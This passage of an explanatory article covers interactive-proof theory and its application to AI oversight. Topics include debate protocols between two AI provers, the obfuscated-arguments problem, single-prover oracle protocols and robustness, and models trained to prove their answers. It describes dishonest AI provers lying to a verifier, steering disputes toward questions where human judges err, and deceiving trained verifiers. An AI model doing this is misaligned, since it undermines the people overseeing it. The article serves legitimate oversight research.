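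The refutation removes the barrier for proofs whose communication is only slightly shorter than the witness. For example, a proof with n / log log n bits would have contradicted the hypothesis, but the algorithm it yields would be slower than the new ones. For proofs with √n bits, the barrier can be based on an older and weaker hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weaker hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with that statement. Because the reduction of Valiant and Vazirani uses randomness, the barrier needs the version of the hypothesis for randomized algorithms.

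The refutation has no practical effect on formulas small enough to write down. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but still estimates that its proven bound beats the best earlier algorithms only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

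None of the theorems on long computations assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, and neither does the argument that the 2016 theorem needs the factor n^δ.

### All polynomial-space computations

A doubly-efficient version of IP = PSPACE would cover polynomial-memory computations of every length. The 2008 protocol already covers the longest ones, because its prover needs about 2^S steps, which is polynomial in T if T is exponential in S. The missing cases lie between n^O(log n) steps and lengths exponential in S. For a program with a million input symbols and a million bits of memory, these are computations of about 2^400 to about 2^1,000,000 steps, again ignoring constants.

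The case of all polynomial-space computations appears to be still open, even after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on October 6, 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow, who co-invented the sumcheck protocol, picks out the most striking results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and a faster way to multiply matrices. None of the results he names concerns doubly-efficient proofs.

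## Using interactive proofs to check AI systems

The theorems so far concern computations specified exactly, as a program or a circuit. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same idea with an AI model as the prover and a person as the verifier. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a language model that learns to write legal contracts. To train it, someone has to judge its drafts, and a small error in any passage can matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But having experts read each long draft in full would be far too expensive. A good protocol would let an expert reach the right verdict after judging only a few passages.

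### Human judgement as an oracle

No program defines what makes a contract passage acceptable, so the only way to find out is to ask a person. Complexity theorists model such a source of answers as an oracle, which the parties can query but not inspect. Web searches and sensor readings can be modeled the same way. A theorem relativizes if it remains true when the prover, the verifier and the computation being checked all have access to the same oracle.

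IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when the machines involved have access to an oracle. Suppose an oracle answers yes or no to every 100-bit question, and the prover claims that the oracle always answers no. A machine with little memory can check this by asking all 2^100 questions. Suppose some protocol also lets an honest prover convince a fast verifier when the claim is true. If the answer to one randomly chosen question is then changed to yes, a cheating prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier will notice only if it happens to ask that question. If it asks a million questions, the chance is less than 10^−24. In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle that defeats single-prover protocols, as Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*.

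The sumcheck protocol avoids this problem by evaluating a polynomial at points other than 0 and 1, because a single wrong value changes the polynomial at almost all of these points. The verifier can evaluate a formula at such points, but an oracle can only answer questions about inputs that exist. For example, a lawyer acting as the oracle can judge both passages of a two-passage contract, but cannot give a value for "passage 57" because the contract has no such passage.

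The 2008 and 2016 protocols depend on the same algebra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the 2016 theorem as the best known result on delegating computations that use limited memory. They cite it only for comparison, because it does not apply when the computation uses a black-box oracle.

### Debate between two provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover that argues the opposite side. In the example with 2^100 questions, the second prover names the question whose answer is yes, and the verifier asks it. With two competing provers that have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativize.

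Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the honest prover needs only polynomial time. Their simplest protocol checks a computation with T steps and memory S:

1. The first prover, A, claims a result and sends the configuration halfway through the computation.
2. The second prover, B, picks the half that it says contains an error.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step remains.
4. The verifier checks this step, asking the oracle if the step includes a query.

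If A's result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and an honest B can find it. If A is honest, both halves are correct, and B loses whichever half it picks. Narrowing a million steps down to one takes about 20 halvings. The honest prover's time is about T log T, the verifier's is about S log T, and the number of oracle queries is constant. The 2016 protocol needs batch verification because its verifier has no second prover to point out the false piece.

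A second version removes the dependence on memory through cross-examination, which lets the parties question independent copies of each prover. A writes out the whole computation, B points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier reads only what it needs to check that point. Running a language model again without the earlier messages is an easy way to get an independent copy.

During training, the models predict how people would answer, and human raters judge only the disputed step. After training, the debate runs without raters, and the user trusts A's answer unless B objects.

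People do not all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider oracles that answer at random with fixed probabilities. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, A leaves out a study and claims that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B disputes this, raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

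The number of judgements depends on how sensitive the computation is. If changing each answer's probability by up to one percentage point changes the final result's probability by less than K points, the verifier needs a number of judgements proportional to K². If K is constant, this number doesn't grow with T, but it can still be large. With the constants in their written protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed question, because the verifier must estimate a probability to within 1/600. A version of the proof that they checked in Lean has different constants. For some computations K is about T, and asking every question would then take fewer judgements.

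### What debate assumes

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi object that debate requires two equally capable models with proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already noted that debate relies on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer the point about ability. The honest prover wins in about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But it must be able to predict human answers accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be able to do this. The computation must also be one that people could check step by step, given enough time. Otherwise, a dishonest prover may be able to quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest prover exponential time to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated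 arguments problem.

A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem but requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing this requirement as an open problem.

The theorems assume that one prover follows the honest strategy, so they don't resolve the point about incentives. If A presents a bad contract and B raises no objection, the verifier accepts it. The proofs don't show whether training will produce a B that objects.

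Debate also depends on its human judges. Irving explains that the theory assumes a long procedure that would give a safe answer if people carried it out in full, and that debate only skips most of the steps. If people make the same mistake on some kind of question, a debater can steer the dispute towards questions of that kind.

### One prover with an oracle

Chen, Kalai and Xi ask whether a single prover can be enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that a general protocol is impossible. Their oracle answers each question at random but gives the same answer if the question is repeated. For any number of steps t, some computations require the verifier to make a number of queries proportional to t, as it would if it ran the computation itself. These are computations whose result can depend on every answer from the oracle.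 This limit holds even for interactive arguments, and even if the verifier may take much longer than t steps.

Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if, for every input, its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The definition allows a changed answer to alter later questions that depend on it.

Their first protocol covers computations that fix all their questions in advance. The prover makes a list of the questions and answers, and the exchange goes as follows:

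1. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that the computation accepts when it uses the answers on this list. At the end, the verifier needs about 1/ε entries of the list.
2. The prover sends these entries. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers.
3. The parties use the 2008 protocol to confirm that these are the questions the computation really asks.

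If the prover's claim is false, the computation rejects with the true list. Because the computation is robust, it also rejects with any list that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The true list is therefore far from every list the computation would accept, so its entries will probably fail the verifier's test unless the prover changes one. The verifier catches a changed answer by asking the oracle, and it probably catches a changed question in step 3.

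For a million questions and ε = 1%, the verifier asks roughly 100 of them, ignoring constant factors and the extra runs that reduce the error. With ℓ questions and a circuit of depth D, the communication is roughly εℓD, so here it is about 10,000 times the depth.

Step 3 fails if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the 2008 protocol would then have to check a computation that uses the oracle. If there are d levels of such questions, the prover first sends a checksum of each level's list, which commits the prover much as in the 2016 protocol. The parties then run one proof of proximity per level, starting with the last, and the verifier asks roughly d/ε questions, up to logarithmic factors.

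If an argument is enough, a simpler protocol needs only a constant number of rounds. The prover commits to the list of answers with a hash and uses Kilian's argument to show that the computation accepts with those answers. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle about each, which takes 200 questions when ε = 1%. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most e^−2, or about 14%.

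Another argument does not require robustness, but it needs an oracle whose answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, obtains the values of both polynomials there, and checks them with a single oracle query. This query is usually not one of the original questions, so the oracle must be able to evaluate its polynomial at any point, which a human judge cannot do. One can extend a database to such a polynomial, but someone then has to compute the extended values, and each generally depends on the whole database.

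None of these protocols uses the 2016 theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* cites it as earlier work on delegating computation, and builds on the 2008 protocol and the 2020 proofs of proximity.

### How robust is a contract?

*How to Avoid Debate* also uses the example of a contract in which every passage must be correct. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that one could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. They do not calculate ε for the contract, but it is easy to calculate from their definition.

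Suppose the contract has N passages and the computation needs the expert's answer to one question about each. If all passages are correct, changing one answer turns acceptance into rejection. One answer is 1/N of the total, so ε has to be smaller than 1/N. The protocols then need more than N questions, ignoring constants, which saves the expert no work compared with judging every passage.

Now suppose the computation uses r answers about each passage, where r is odd, and takes the majority. Even if everyone agrees, changing (r + 1)/2 answers about one passage changes the result. There are rN answers, so ε must be less than (r + 1)/(2rN). For 1,000 passages and five questions about each, ε is below 0.0006. The argument with 2/ε queries then requires more than 3,300 questions. This is fewer than the 5,000 in the repeated computation, but judging each passage once takes only 1,000. More repetition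 does not help, because 1/ε is always larger than N.

Different questions could make the computation robust, such as whether a random half of the passages is free of errors. If even one passage is wrong, the answer to about half of these questions is no, so a few are enough to detect an error. But a person has to read half the contract to answer each one.

Debate handles this example much better, because B can point to the bad passage. Repetition also works better in debate. If people's answers vary, the plain computation has a sensitivity K of about N, since a small chance of error on each passage adds up over all of them. But if a large majority agrees about every passage, a number of repetitions proportional to log N keeps K constant, because a small shift in everyone's answers then hardly ever changes a majority. Robustness is a stricter requirement because the changed answers may all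 fall on the same passage.

### An oracle problem that quantum computers can solve

BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Without an oracle, every problem in BQP has an interactive proof with a single prover, because IP = PSPACE and PSPACE contains BQP. In *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (September 2026), Bouland, Huang and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which some problem in BQP has no such proof.

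Bouland and colleagues use a problem in which the parties have oracle access to two yes/no functions, f and g, and the task is to decide whether f is correlated with the Fourier transform of g. A quantum computer can decide this with a constant number of queries. For a classical verifier, they represent the best possible prover as a tree that averages over the verifier's coin tosses and takes the maximum over the prover's replies. They show that in any protocol, correlated functions and random ones give almost the same acceptance probability. In November 2026, *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* extended the result to problems that a quantum computer solves without error.

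Two provers can solve the problem. Aaronson and colleagues had already constructed a classical proof system for BQP with several provers that works with every oracle. The verifier asks one prover for all the values it wants to check and another for just one of them, and rejects if they disagree. Unlike debaters, who argue for opposite answers and hear everything the other says, these provers argue for the same answer and can't communicate, which lets the verifier catch them. They also seem to need more power than a quantum computer has. Debaters with unlimited computing power can solve the problem too, since debate works for all of PSPACE with any oracle.

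### Models trained to prove their answers

*How to Avoid Debate* reports no experiments and leaves open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. Guy Rothblum, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 theorem, has worked on experiments in which the computation is exactly specified and no oracle is needed. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum observe that a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about its answer to any particular question. So they train a model to prove its answers to a fixed verifier. Soundness holds for every input and every model because it depends only on the verifier. Training affects how often the model succeeds in proving a correct answer.

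They tested this with a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the multipliers 3 and −2, since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

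Amit and her colleagues compared three ways of training:

- A model that learned to imitate accepted proofs proved its answer for about 60% of inputs.
- Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted raised this to about 78%.
- A model that imitated proofs with the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm written out reached about 96%.

All three models gave the correct answer about 99% of the time, so in most failures the answer was correct but the proof was faulty. The proof is a single message that the verifier can check with a few multiplications. The experiment uses neither the 2008 protocol nor the 2016 one.

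In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day train the verifier as well as the provers. They compare several protocols, with one or more provers, on a small problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure and on checking code with language models. A trained verifier can handle tasks for which nobody has written a checking program, but its soundness also depends on training, including how well the provers used in training searched for ways to deceive it.
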